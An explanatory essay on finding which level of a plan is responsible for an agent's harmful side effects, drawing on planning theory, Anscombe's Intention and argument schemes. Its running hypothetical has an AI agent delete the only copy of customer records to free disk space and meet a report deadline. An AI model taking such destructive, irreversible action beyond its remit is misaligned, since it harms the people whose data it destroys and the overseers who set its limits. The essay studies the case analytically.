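# Tracing an AI agent's unintended side effects to the subgoal responsible

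## Plans, subgoals and the question of which level is responsible

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal, such as a person, a robot, or a program that runs commands on a computer. Most goals take more than one action, so the agent breaks its goal into subgoals, and breaks those down again until it reaches steps it can carry out directly. Sometimes a step causes damage that was not part of the goal. Anyone who wants to prevent a repeat must then decide whether to change the step, the subgoal that led the agent to choose it, or something higher in the plan, up to the original goal.

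No field has an established method for deciding which level of a plan is responsible for a side effect. Parts of one exist in the philosophy of action, theories of causation, and automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can work out sequences of actions. Researchers studying language-model agents have begun to trace errors through plans, but mostly errors that made a task fail. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) traces a wrong answer back through subtasks to a faulty step, and *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) prompts an evaluator to look for plan flaws such as redundant actions. Finding the responsible subgoal is harder when an agent completes its task but damages something along the way, because no part of the plan failed.

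Suppose a software agent is asked at midnight to finish a sales report by 6 a.m. The report needs a table of the year's sales, the query that builds the table needs 50 GB of free disk space, and the disk is full. The agent finds a large old archive and deletes it, destroying the only copy of several thousand customer records. It then runs the query and delivers the report at 4:30 a.m.

### Planning backwards from a goal

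The usual way to build a plan is to work backwards from the goal. The philosopher John Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998), traces the idea back at least to Aristotle. The agent looks for an action A that it knows would achieve the goal G in circumstances C, knowledge that Pollock writes as (A/C) ➤ G. If C already holds, the agent only has to do A. Otherwise C becomes a subgoal, and the agent looks for an action that would bring C about, and so on until it reaches circumstances that already hold.

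Pollock gives the example of lighting a fire. Striking a match would work if the agent has a match and tinder, so having both becomes the new subgoal. A single action rarely supplies both, so the agent plans for each separately and merges the two plans. Pollock warns that merging can fail because two plans that work in isolation may undermine each other when combined.

The midnight agent reasons in the same way. Running the query would produce the table, provided 50 GB is free. It isn't, so freeing 50 GB becomes a subgoal. Deleting the archive would free the space, provided the archive is there and the agent has permission to delete it. Both conditions hold, so the search stops. The agent never has to consider what is in the archive, because each conditional links an action only to the goal it would achieve.

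Planning involves working back from desired effects to the actions that produce them, and breaking those actions into smaller steps. Young, Pollack and Moore (1994), in *Decomposition and Causality in Partial-order Planning*, illustrate the difference with a trip to the airport. Deciding to take a taxi because you want to be at the airport is choosing an action for its effect. Deciding to phone the taxi company and then open the front door so that you hear the car pull up is working out the steps of taking a taxi. Their planner records both kinds of decision. A causal link runs from a step to a later step or goal that needs one of its effects. A decomposition link runs from a subgoal to the parts the agent broke it into.

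Put together, the decomposition links give a goal tree, with the top goal above, subgoals below it and single steps at the bottom:

```
Finish the sales report by 6 a.m.
├── Produce the sales table
│   ├── Free 50 GB of disk space
│   │   └── Delete the old archive   (customer records lost)
│   └── Run the full query
└── Write the text around the table
```

The lines are decomposition links. Causal links run across the tree. One goes from deleting the archive to running the query, which needs the space, and another goes from the query to the writing, which needs the table. Pollock describes the function of causal links as explanatory, because they record why the agent built the plan as it did. That helps with repairs when a step fails to achieve its purpose. The same record is useful when a step achieves its purpose but also causes harm.

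The tree above shows only what the agent chose, but responsibility depends on what else it could have chosen. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) describes a fuller tree, in which a goal branches into alternative methods, any one of which is enough, and each method branches into parts that are all required. A space station, for example, can increase its available power by generating more or by using less. Similarly, "free 50 GB" might have had a second branch, "compress the old log files", and "produce the sales table" might have had one that used a smaller query.

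The other complication is that a step can serve more than one subgoal. Young and colleagues imagine a traveller who wants to visit a friend in Santa Fe and bring a gift. Pittsburgh's airport has good shops, so one taxi ride there serves both the flight and the shopping. If the ride caused some harm, there would be two paths from it up to the top-level goal, one through the flight and one through the shopping.

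### What counts as a side effect

Planning researchers often use "side effect" very broadly. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise define it as any real-world change, good or bad, that comes from executing the plan and that was not explicitly prescribed by the goal. In one of their examples, a robot truck whose stated goal is only to reach a factory leaks oil on the way, so that a beaver and a raccoon can no longer get about. They worry that people who write goals may not think of the vase in the robot's path, or may expect the machine to fill in the obvious as a human colleague would. Similarly, the person who ordered the sales report did not add "and keep the customer records" and would have found it odd to need to say so.

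This wide definition counts both the loss of the records and the 50 GB of free space as side effects, since the goal mentioned neither. Klassen and colleagues concede in a footnote that their notion may not match everyday use.

Philosophers draw a different line, between harm caused as a means and harm caused as a side effect. Under the principle of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits to Thomas Aquinas, one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that one may not cause as a means. In the standard pair of cases, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians will die. Even if the deaths are equally many and equally certain, they are a means for the terror bomber and a side effect for the tactical bomber.

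The philosophers' sense is more useful for tracing harm: a side effect is a change the plan causes that is neither its goal nor a means to it. Causal links connect a harm that served as a means to the subgoal that called for it, but a side effect has no such link. Young, Moore and Pollack, in *Towards a Principled Representation of Discourse Plans*, use their links in roughly this way to separate effects that help achieve the top goals from those that don't matter to them. The free space has a causal link to the query. The loss of the records has no such link, and the report would have been the same if a second copy had existed.

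The boundary is not always clear. Deleting the only copy of some records is very close to destroying them, and the encyclopedia's entry reports no clear resolution of what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Harms that no plan could avoid are also disputed. Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, argues that an intermediate outcome counts as intended if the intended outcome cannot occur without it, and adds that a side effect may fail to occur even when the plan succeeds. Read strictly, that addition would exclude from side effects any harm that accompanies every successful plan. The tactical bomber is a good reason to count such harms as side effects, because he may be unable to hit the target without killing the civilians even though their deaths do not serve his purpose.

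### Why the counterfactual test always reaches the top

An obvious way to find the part of a plan responsible for a harm is to imagine removing parts and see whether the harm disappears. Courts do this with a counterfactual test called the "but-for" test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* defines it as whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for the defendant's action. Robertson (2009) sets out the procedure for a negligence case: identify the injury, identify the conduct, then imagine the defendant correcting that conduct just enough that it is no longer negligent, with everything else unchanged.

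Every node on the path passes the test, because the customer records would still exist if any one of them were removed. The agent deleted the archive only to get 50 GB, which it needed only for the table. It needed the table only for the report, and it would have done nothing all night if nobody had asked for a report.

In general, an agent adopts each subgoal to serve a goal above it, so removing the top goal removes the reason for every step below, including the harmful one. The test also picks out causes outside the plan. The encyclopedia's entry notes that timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee observe that if causation is this kind of dependence, the causes of an email include the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. They quote the philosopher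 David Lewis, who built the best-known theory of this kind. Lewis called singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and declined to explain how people do it, but someone repairing a plan still has to do it.

The test also has the weakness of not specifying what replaces the thing removed. In the encyclopedia's example, a defendant destroys a life preserver, and a sailor later drowns for want of one. The test doesn't settle whether, without that act, the life preserver would be intact or heavy seas would have destroyed it. Plans make this problem worse, because an agent that loses one means will normally look for another. Suppose an agent deletes an old archive from a disk where every large file holds customer records that exist nowhere else. Whether records would be lost without that deletion depends on whether the agent is assumed to keep its subgoal. If it keeps the subgoal, it deletes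 some other archive and other customers' records are lost, but if it does nothing, no records are lost.

Lawyers partly solve this problem by testing only the aspect of the conduct that was at fault. If a speeding train reaches a spot just as a tree falls there, they should ask whether the speeding was necessary for the collision, not whether driving the train was. This test requires knowing which aspect was at fault, which is what someone tracing a side effect through a plan is trying to find out.

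### The responsible subgoal

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, whom Bebb and Beebee also quote, thinks that a central purpose of naming causes is to find interventions that will work. This suggests that, instead of removing a subgoal, an investigator could keep it, vary everything beneath it, and check whether any way of achieving it would have spared the records.

On the path from the harmful step up to the top goal, the responsible subgoal is the highest node that the agent could not have achieved without the harm, given its options. This is a working definition, not an established one. The node may be the harmful step itself or the top goal. "Responsible" here means causally responsible. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question, and Ashton objects that the label "side effect" already reduces blame without argument.

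The answer for the midnight agent depends on what alternatives it had. If compressing old log files would have freed 50 GB in twenty minutes, the subgoal of freeing space was harmless, and the choice to delete is responsible. Suppose instead that every way of freeing 50 GB destroys customer records, but a smaller query that fits in the space already available would have produced a good enough table by the deadline. Then the subgoal "free 50 GB" is responsible, and it would have made no difference which archive the agent picked. If the smaller query wouldn't work either, and no plan delivers the report by 6 a.m. with the records intact, the task itself is responsible.

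The second column of the table below gives the result of the counterfactual test, assuming that nothing replaces the missing node. The other columns show whether the agent could have achieved the node while keeping the records. The highest "no" in a column marks the responsible subgoal.

| Node | Records safe without it? | Harmless way, if compression works | Harmless way, if only a smaller query works | Harmless way, if neither works |
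|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the sales report by 6 a.m. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Produce the sales table | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Free 50 GB of disk space | yes | yes | no | no |
| Delete the old archive | yes | no | no | no |

An effect of a subgoal is unavoidable if it holds after every successful way of achieving that subgoal, and possible if it holds after only some of them. In planning terms, an unavoidable effect is a "must" effect, and *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) shows how to compute it. Losing the records is a possible effect of freeing 50 GB when compression works, but an unavoidable one when every file on the disk is precious.

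The answer depends heavily on the words "given its options". If the agent had a second disk, it could have copied the archive before deleting it. Then even the subgoal "delete the old archive" would not have forced the loss, and the fault would be only that the agent deleted without making a copy. Asking for more storage would also be an option if a manager with the authority to grant it were awake at midnight. It seems right to count options the agent had but never thought of, since an agent that overlooks its compression tool needs a different repair from one that has no such tool. A log of what the agent did will therefore rarely be enough to identify the responsible subgoal, because someone also has to find out what else the agent could have done.

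Subgoals also inherit conditions from the goals above them, which are easy to miss when looking at one node alone. Here, "free 50 GB" has to be read as "free 50 GB in time for a 6 a.m. report". If compression would have taken until noon, it would have freed the space harmlessly but too late, and the subgoal would have no harmless method that helps. Pollock's warning about merged plans also applies, because running compression alongside the query might slow the query past the deadline, even though either would have finished comfortably alone.

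The level we hold responsible determines what the agent does next time. Suppose every archive holds unique records and we blame only the subgoal "delete the old archive". The agent puts that archive off limits, but the following night it needs 50 GB again and repeats the harm by deleting a different one. Now suppose compression would have worked, but we blame "free 50 GB" or the goal of writing the report. The agent then stops clearing disks or writing reports, giving up a harmless goal when a change of method would have been enough.

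The links in a goal tree narrow the search to a path, but they do not by themselves determine which level on that path to choose. Young, Moore and Pollack give the example of a speaker, Sharon, who wants to convince Harry that a politician will vote against NAFTA. She argues that the politician is an ally of the unions because the politician's district is industrial. Harry doubts that the district is industrial. Their planner can trace the failure from that remark up through the links to the main claim, and it then has three places to replan: defend the point about the district, find other evidence of the union alliance, or argue for the main claim some other way.

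If the trace ends at the top goal, there is no subgoal left to replan. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021), describe a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives fast through puddles. If every road to the destination has puddles, they class the side effect as unavoidable, and the car must trade off doing its task against sparing the pedestrians. They argue that this trade-off requires user feedback because it depends on how much harm the users will tolerate. For the midnight agent, the equivalent is to ask whoever ordered the report whether having it by 6 a.m. is worth the customer records.

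## Anscombe's man at the pump: climbing a plan by asking "Why?"

The responsible subgoal lies somewhere on the path from the harmful step to the top goal, so an investigator needs the path before choosing a level on it. If nobody wrote the plan down, the investigator can recover it by asking the agent why it took the step, then asking why about each answer. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built a theory of intentional action on the question "Why?" in *Intention* (1957), and her best-known example involves a harm.

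A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house are party chiefs and their families. The chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has calculated that if the people in the house die, good people will come to power, and he has told the pumper about both the poison and this calculation.

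Many descriptions are true of the man as he pumps. His arm is going up and down, and certain muscles are contracting. His shadow falls on a rockery and, from one spot, looks like a face. The pump is clicking rhythmically. He is filling the cistern and poisoning a household. Anscombe wanted to know which of these descriptions pick out what he is doing intentionally.

### Going up the series

Her test is whether the question "Why are you doing that?" applies, when it is used to ask for a reason for acting. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this use of "Why?" from two others. If someone announces that the cafeteria is serving french fries, we may ask "Why?" to get their evidence, such as a sign they read. If the lights go out, we are asking for a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly walks out of a lecture, we are asking for his reason, perhaps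 that he needed more coffee.

Suppose we ask the man at the pump why he is moving his arm up and down. He is working the pump. If we keep asking why, we learn that he is doing that to fill the house's water supply, and filling the supply to poison the people who live there. Each answer describes the same act more broadly, by taking in more of the surroundings, rather than a second thing he does after moving his arm. Because his hand is on the handle, moving his arm is working the pump, and because the pipe runs to the house, working the pump is filling its supply. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as an order among many of the descriptions that are true of an action.

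Anscombe labels the four descriptions A to D. Each one after A gives the intention with which the man does what the previous one describes, and D gives the intention with which he does all the others. Pollock's planner produces the same order by working backwards from a goal, whereas Anscombe's questioner starts with the action and finds out what the agent wanted. She adds that she is describing an order, and that the steps need not have passed through anyone's mind. A person who has worked the same pump for years can answer every "Why?" without having deliberated that morning.

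The answers have to make sense as a plan. Anscombe says a man is doing P in order that Q only if he treats "But if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. In her example, someone can't be going upstairs to get a camera that he knows is in the basement. The answers only have to fit the agent's own view of what leads to what, which can be wrong. Asking "Why?" therefore recovers the plan as the agent understood it, including any links that would never have worked.

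### Where the series ends

Up to a point, the answers describe what the man is doing now, and after that they describe what he hopes will follow. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, puts the break between changing the regime, which he counts as part of the action, and the utopia the man hopes this will bring, because the man has no working idea of how one would lead to the other. The break could also reasonably go earlier, since the regime has not yet changed while the man is still pumping.

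Exactly where the break falls matters little for tracing harm. A hope beyond the break can still be the reason for everything below it, so it belongs in the goal tree.

The questions stop when the agent says what is good about the thing it wants. Anscombe calls this a desirability characterisation, and asking "What for?" after it makes no sense. Someone can also stop the series at the bottom by answering "For no particular reason". The question still applies, so the act is intentional, but it has no further purpose. If such an act does harm, the step is itself the top goal, so there is no higher level to consider.

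The series of answers to "Why?" ends less clearly when an agent is following orders. Asked why it was writing a sales report, the midnight agent could only answer that someone told it to. Anscombe discusses a similar answer, "I put it down because he told me to", as a case where the line between a reason and a mere cause is not sharp. The person who gave the order can continue the series, and may know that the report was for a meeting at noon, in which case the 6 a.m. deadline could have been several hours later.

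### "I was not aware I was doing that"

Suppose that nobody told the pumper about the poison. If we ask him why he is poisoning the household, he says he wasn't aware he was doing that. He is refusing the question, which shows that he is poisoning them unintentionally, although he is pumping intentionally.

An agent can know its act under one description and not under another. A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He might know about the noise but not that the plank is Smith's. In a passage reprinted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, Anscombe points out that sawing Smith's plank is not something he does in addition to sawing the plank. Similarly, the command the midnight agent used to delete an old archive was the same command that destroyed the only copy of the customer records. Checking whether the agent had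 carried out the right step would not have revealed the harm, because the step was right under the only description it considered.

Anscombe treats the refusal as a claim, which may be a lie and is not always believable. If the man with the saw says he didn't know he was sawing a plank, we would have to work out what he could mean. Perhaps he has never heard the word "plank".

The other way to refuse the question is to say that the movement was involuntary, like the jerk of a leg when a doctor taps the knee. Speaks argues that to rule out such movements, the test must require the agent to know what it is doing without having to observe it. A patient whose arm a machine is moving in circles may see in a mirror exactly what her arm is doing, but she isn't doing it intentionally. This stricter rule excludes too much, because someone trying to make ten carbon copies at once may do so intentionally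 without knowing whether the tenth came out until he checks. A looser rule, which requires only that there be something the agent believes it is doing, allows for the copies but can't separate what a person does on purpose from what comes with it, as when someone flips a light switch and so alerts a burglar. Awareness alone therefore can't sort intended from unintended effects, so an investigator must also ask what the effect was for.

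### The man who only wants his pay

In the variant of Anscombe's example most useful for tracing, the man pumping knows the water is poisoned and doesn't care. Asked why he is poisoning the household, he says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job". He hasn't given a reason for poisoning anyone, and Anscombe holds that his reply falls outside the range of answers that mark an action as intentional. He intentionally fills the water supply, knowing that the water is poisonous, but poisoning the household is not part of his plan.

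If saying this made it true, a murderer could clear himself just by saying it. That worry is one of Anscombe's reasons for denying that an intention is a separate inner item that a person attaches to behaviour. If it were, Millgram explains, any description could go with any behaviour, and chopping vegetables at home could count as part of the cook's commute. Millgram doubts that this argument defeats philosophers such as Michael Bratman, for whom an intention is a mental state that directs the action and so has to fit it. On both views, though, what the pumper says has to agree with what he does. If he turned up on his day off, or pumped until he heard that the chiefs were ill, we wouldn't believe him. The series depends on accurate answers, and a language-model agent's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

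The goal trees below apply if both men are telling the truth. They leave out the arm movement and show the harm beside the step that causes it.

```
THE ASSASSIN
Get good people into power
└── Kill the party chiefs
    └── Poison the people in the house
        └── Fill the house's water supply
            └── Work the pump   (chiefs and families die)

THE HIRED MAN
Earn the day's pay
└── Fill the house's water supply
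    └── Work the pump   (chiefs and families die)
```

The two men make the same movements and the same people die. The assassin poisons them as a step toward his final goal. The hired man's chain of reasons runs from supplying the water to earning his pay, and the poisoning branches off as a side effect of supplying the water.

Which of the hired man's subgoals is responsible depends on what else he could have done. Suppose the household would ignore any warning. If he could have carried water from a clean well nearby, he could have filled the supply harmlessly, so the responsible node is "work the pump". If there was no other water, he couldn't have filled the supply without poisoning the household. The responsible node is then "fill the house's water supply", provided he could have earned his pay another way, such as by mending a fence for his employer. If pumping was the only paid work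 he could get that day, the responsible node is "earn the day's pay".

If the household would have listened to a warning, the fault lies at the bottom of the tree, in his pumping without warning anyone. He could have worked the pump and told them not to drink, so no node in the tree forced the deaths.

The assassin has the same options for filling the cistern harmlessly, but clean water and a warning would both defeat his purpose in filling it. His subgoal inherits a condition from the goal above, so we have to read it as "fill the house's water supply in a way that kills the party chiefs". Killing the chiefs necessarily involves their deaths, so the only open question is whether good people could have come to power without the killing. If an arrest would have been enough, the subgoal of killing the chiefs is responsible for their deaths. If nothing else would have worked, the top goal of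 bringing good people to power is responsible.

The families' deaths do nothing to bring good people to power, so they are a side effect even of the assassin's plan, in the sense used by the doctrine of double effect. If he could have attacked the chiefs at their offices, then the subgoal responsible for the families' deaths is "poison the people in the house", one level below the node responsible for the chiefs' deaths. A single step can therefore cause two harms that trace to different subgoals, so an investigator has to run the test separately for each harm.

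The table compares three pumpers, including the one who doesn't know about the poison, on the assumption that a clean well is within reach, that warnings would do no good and that arresting the chiefs would have been enough.

| | Doesn't know of the poison | Knows, wants only his pay | Wants the chiefs dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is he poisoning them? | "I was not aware I was doing that" | "I didn't care about that" | To get good people into power |
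| Is the poisoning part of his plan? | no | no | yes |
| Subgoal responsible for the chiefs' deaths | Work the pump | Work the pump | Kill the party chiefs |

The first two men produce the same result, although most people would blame them very differently. Connecting the pump to the clean well would make both harmless, and they would still earn their wages, but the assassin would look for more poison.

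### Accordions and act trees

In *Action and Responsibility* (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the ease with which we widen and narrow descriptions of what people do the "accordion effect". If a man opens a door and this startles someone inside, we can say that he opened the door and thereby caused the other person to be startled, or just that he startled him. We can also narrow the description to a turn of the wrist, or widen it to include a distant result. Likewise, we can say that the man at the pump moved his arm or that he killed a household.

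Stretching the description of an act to include its results differs from climbing a plan by asking "Why?". The two are easy to confuse in the assassin's case, because both lead from moving his arm to the poisoning. For the hired man, stretching the description leads to the household's deaths, while asking why he acted leads to his wages. The accordion effect covers results whether or not anyone wanted them, so it can connect a step to a harm that no answer to "Why?" would mention.

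It also means that the wording of an incident report is poor evidence of which level is responsible. "The agent ran a delete command" and "the agent destroyed the customer records" can describe the same event, and using the second doesn't mean the fault lies higher in the plan. The first does make the harm easier to overlook. God and the Good Life gives a military example, in which people speak of a "targeted elimination" with "collateral damage" when they mean that bombing a target will kill innocent people.

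Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) diagrammed these relations. Goldman disagreed with Anscombe about how many acts there are. Anscombe held that the pumper performs one act with many descriptions, just as "the laptop" and "the computer on my desk" can refer to one machine. *Act individuation and basic acts* calls this view coarse-grained. On Goldman's fine-grained view, moving the arm, working the pump and poisoning the household are different acts, and the man does the later ones by doing the earlier ones.

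An act tree puts the most basic act at the bottom and draws a line up to each act that the agent performs by doing it. In one of Goldman's examples, a chess player moves his hand, and by doing so moves his queen, checkmates his opponent and gives the opponent a heart attack. He also frightens away a fly by moving his hand, and that act goes on a separate branch. Some lines stand for causes, as with the fly, and others for conventions, since the queen's position is checkmate only under the rules of chess.

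Tracing doesn't require settling how many acts there are, but an act tree is useful because it can include things the agent never meant to do. A line in an act tree means "by", whereas a line in a goal tree means "in order to". In the hired man's act tree, he works the pump by moving his arm. By working the pump, he clicks out the rhythm and fills the water supply. By filling the supply, he earns his pay and poisons the household.

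The harm separates from the purpose at the fork, so the fork is a good place to start looking for alternatives. An investigator can ask whether the man could have filled the supply another way and still been paid, without poisoning anyone. The midnight agent's fork is at the deletion, which freed 50 GB and also destroyed the records. The responsible subgoal may still be higher than the fork. An act tree shows only what the agent did and leaves out its alternatives. If every file on the disk had held unique records, deleting any of them would have destroyed records, but the tree for that night would look the same.

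Psychologists have used act trees to study how people understand actions. *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (Levine, Leslie and Mikhail, 2018) proposed them as a tool for theories that moral intuitions are computed from structured mental representations of what someone did. Such a tree represents how people see the structure of an act, but it doesn't show what else the agent could have done. For example, people may all agree that the pumper poisoned the household by filling its cistern, yet know nothing about the well.

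### What the reasons leave out

Anscombe's condition for doing P in order that Q concerns whether P would lead to Q. But to find the responsible subgoal, we need to know whether the agent could have achieved Q without P, or with a version of P that did no harm. An agent can truthfully answer every "Why?" without giving this information.

A later example of Anscombe's, which Millgram quotes, makes the gap easy to see. A man, by putting ink on paper, signs a petition to the governor of his state or prison. By signing, he joins a campaign to have people tortured under interrogation. He joins because he promised some conspirators he would, and he wants to avoid trouble with them. In a goal tree, the top goal is to avoid trouble with the conspirators, and the subgoals below it are, in descending order, to keep the promise, join the campaign, and sign the petition.

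If the harm is the support he gives to torture, the responsible subgoal is at least as high as keeping the promise, because that support is what he promised. Whether it is higher depends on whether he has another way to avoid trouble. If he is a free inhabitant of the state, he could perhaps avoid the conspirators by moving away, in which case keeping the promise is the responsible subgoal. If he is a prisoner, signing may be his only way to avoid trouble, in which case the top goal is responsible. His reasons are the same in both cases, so he would give the same answers to every question.

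Anscombe did think that how a person considers the alternatives could matter morally. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, her pamphlet against an honorary degree for the president who ordered the atomic bombings, she allows that someone who attacks military targets as carefully as possible is not a murderer, even though innocent people are certain to die. But she adds that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". She doesn't say which possibilities she means, but they presumably include other ways of hitting the target. A statement of the attacker's purpose doesn't tell us whether the attacker had other ways to achieve it.

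The midnight agent would also give the same answers to "Why?" whether or not compressing the log files would have worked, even though the responsible subgoal is different in the two cases.

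## Hal's insulin: questioning a plan at each level when a side effect appears

Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Through no fault of his own, Hal has lost his insulin, and he will die if he doesn't get some soon. Carla keeps insulin at her house, but Hal doesn't have her permission to enter. If he breaks in and takes it, he will live, but Carla will need it soon and may die without it.

The legal theorist Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take Carla's insulin but should compensate her. Another legal theorist, George Christie, replied that Hal would be justified even if he had no money, because nobody should die of poverty, and concluded that Hal has no obligation to pay even when he can. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon build a model of the problem that a computer can run. They state the case for an action in a standard form and challenge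 it with a fixed list of questions. Some of these questions reveal what the action would damage and what else the agent could do, whereas asking the agent "Why?" reveals what it wanted.

### The parts of an argument for acting

An argument scheme is a template for a common kind of argument. An argument that fits the template gives a provisional reason for its conclusion, which opponents test with the template's critical questions. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed a simple scheme for reasoning about what to do: if an agent has a goal and an action is enough to achieve it, the agent ought to do that action. His four critical questions are whether there are other ways to achieve the goal, whether the action is possible, whether the agent has other goals to consider, and whether the action has other consequences to consider.

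The word "goal" is ambiguous here, as Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) point out in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*. They imagine a traveller in Liverpool whose friend is about to leave London for Australia. The traveller might catch the 1.30 train to be in London before 4.30, to see the friend, or because friendship requires a goodbye. Walton's question about other ways to achieve the goal has a different answer in each case. The traveller could drive if the goal is to be in London, say goodbye at Heathrow Airport if it is to see the friend, or perhaps just telephone and apologise if it is to meet the demands of friendship.

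Their scheme therefore splits Walton's goal into a result, a goal and a value. Under it, the agent should do the action in the current circumstances because it brings about a result, which achieves a goal, which promotes a value. In *Evaluating practical reasoning*, Walton also came to think that one scheme was not enough, and replaced his with two, a purely instrumental one and a more complex one that includes values.

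| Part of the argument | The traveller | Hal |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | The friend is about to leave London | Hal has no insulin |
| Action | Catch the 1.30 train | Take Carla's insulin |
| Result | The traveller is in London by 4.15 | Hal has insulin and Carla has none |
| Goal | See the friend | Hal stays alive |
| Value | Friendship | Hal's life |

An action's result includes everything that is true afterward, whether or not the agent wanted it. Carla's lack of insulin is part of the result of Hal's action but not part of his goal.

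*Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) sorts the critical questions, now seventeen, into three stages. Eight concern how to describe the problem, such as whether the action would have the stated result. Two concern facts the agent may not know, including what other people will do. The other seven concern the choice of action and are the most useful for tracing harm. Questions 5, 6 and 7 concern whether there is another way to bring about the same result, achieve the same goal, or promote the same value. Questions 8 and 9 concern whether the action has a side effect that demotes the value it was meant to promote or some other value.

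### Searching upwards for a harmless alternative

The traveller's reasons form a goal tree:

```
Be a good friend
└── See the friend before the flight to Australia
    └── Be in London before 4.30 p.m.
        └── Catch the 1.30 train   (a child left alone)
```

Suppose the traveller has promised to look after a neighbour's child until 3 p.m., so catching the train would mean leaving the child alone. Question 5 is whether the traveller could be in London before 4.30 some other way. Driving wouldn't help, because nobody can drive 200 miles in an hour and a half. Question 6 is whether the traveller could see the friend some other way. If the flight leaves late in the evening, the traveller can set off at 3 p.m. and say goodbye at Heathrow. The search stops there, and the responsible subgoal is being in London before 4.30, because that required leaving the child and seeing the friend didn't.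 If the flight left at 5 p.m., the search would continue to question 7, the traveller would have to telephone, and the responsible subgoal would be seeing the friend.

Atkinson and colleagues treat these questions as separate ways to attack a proposal and don't use them to assign responsibility. But asking them in this order tests the goal tree one level at a time from the bottom. The first goal that can be achieved by a harmless alternative can stay, and the node just below it is responsible. The alternative has to meet the conditions set by the goals above it, which is why driving to London at 3 p.m. doesn't count. It also has to be harmless, so the investigator has to ask the side-effect questions about each alternative.

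Question 5 needs a looser reading than its formal definition. Formally, a result assigns true or false to every proposition in the model, so if the model records that the child is alone, any other action with exactly the same result also leaves the child alone. To find a harmless alternative, we have to read "the same result" as only the part of the result that the plan needs.

Most plans have more levels than this scheme. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, treat plans as chains of inferences from goals to subgoals, as Pollock does. An investigator can ask about alternatives at every link. Fairclough (2016), in *A dialectical profile for the evaluation of practical arguments*, similarly proposes a single repeating procedure for testing means and goals.

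### Hal's options

Hal's goal tree is short, because keeping Hal alive is both the goal and the value it promotes:

```
Keep Hal alive
└── Get insulin for Hal
    └── Take Carla's insulin   (Carla may die)
```

The model has two values for each person, life and freedom, and a person loses freedom by running out of money. Hal's life and Carla's life are separate values, so Carla's death falls under question 9, as damage to some other value. If the model had a single value called "life", her death would fall under question 8, because Hal would be damaging the value he was acting to protect.

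Hal can't get insulin another way, because in the story he has no time to buy any. The simplest version of the model left this out, so Hal could buy a replacement. For a computer simulation, the modellers had to add a variable for whether the chemist was open. The model also has no treatment other than insulin, so asking questions 6 and 7 yields nothing.

That makes "keep Hal alive" look responsible for any harm to Carla, but taking her insulin doesn't always kill her. If Hal has money, he can compensate her by buying her more before she needs it, and if Carla has money, she can buy it herself. Compensation adds a step to Hal's plan without replacing any node, just as copying the archive before deleting it would have added a step to the midnight agent's plan.

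| Who has money? | Can both survive? | What is responsible if Carla dies? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | The top goal, "keep Hal alive" |
| Only Hal | yes, if Hal compensates her | Taking the insulin without compensating her |
| Only Carla | yes, if Carla buys more | Depends on whether Hal could count on her to buy it |
| Both | yes, if either pays | Taking the insulin without making sure that one of them pays |

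Question 17, whether the other agent is certain to do its part, matters in the last two rows. In the simulation, when both had money, neither acted at first after Hal took the insulin. Carla waited for compensation until her health became critical, then bought the insulin herself. In a second simulation, the government gave insulin to anyone without it. Carla then stopped buying her own, and Hal stopped compensating her unless he put her interests before his own. An alternative that relies on someone else can stop working because that person is relying on a third party.

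The table assumes we know who has money, but Hal doesn't know whether Carla does. If he has money himself, compensating her is the only choice he can be sure is right, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon side with Coleman. If he has none, taking her insulin might kill her or might only cost her the price of replacing it. They call taking it excusable, because Carla may be able to save herself and expecting Hal to die to protect her money would be too demanding.

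### Why it saves work to start low

An investigator could search from the top down instead, but starting at the bottom usually saves work for an agent that has to repair its plan. The reason comes from Michael Bratman's theory of planning, which Cariani summarises in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. In this theory, a plan is a set of intentions linked as means to ends. Someone who has to feed a family of four for a weekend may intend to cook pasta on Saturday, and therefore to buy the ingredients first. The plan is partial, so she can intend to buy cheese and decide how much later. It also limits what she has to think about, because she can ignore options unrelated to feeding the family.

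Plans are useful only if they are fairly stable. Cariani gives the example of someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a Broadway show in New York. Then a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. The traveller reconsiders the plan by reopening the question of where to go, and revises it by choosing the concert and cancelling the hotel. If the hotel had closed instead, the traveller could have found another one and kept the train tickets.

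In general, a change lower in the tree leaves more of the plan intact, but it is only worth making if it removes the harm. If the midnight agent compresses log files instead of deleting the archive, it can run the same query and write the same report. If it makes a higher change, such as switching to a smaller query, it might also have to rewrite the text around the table.

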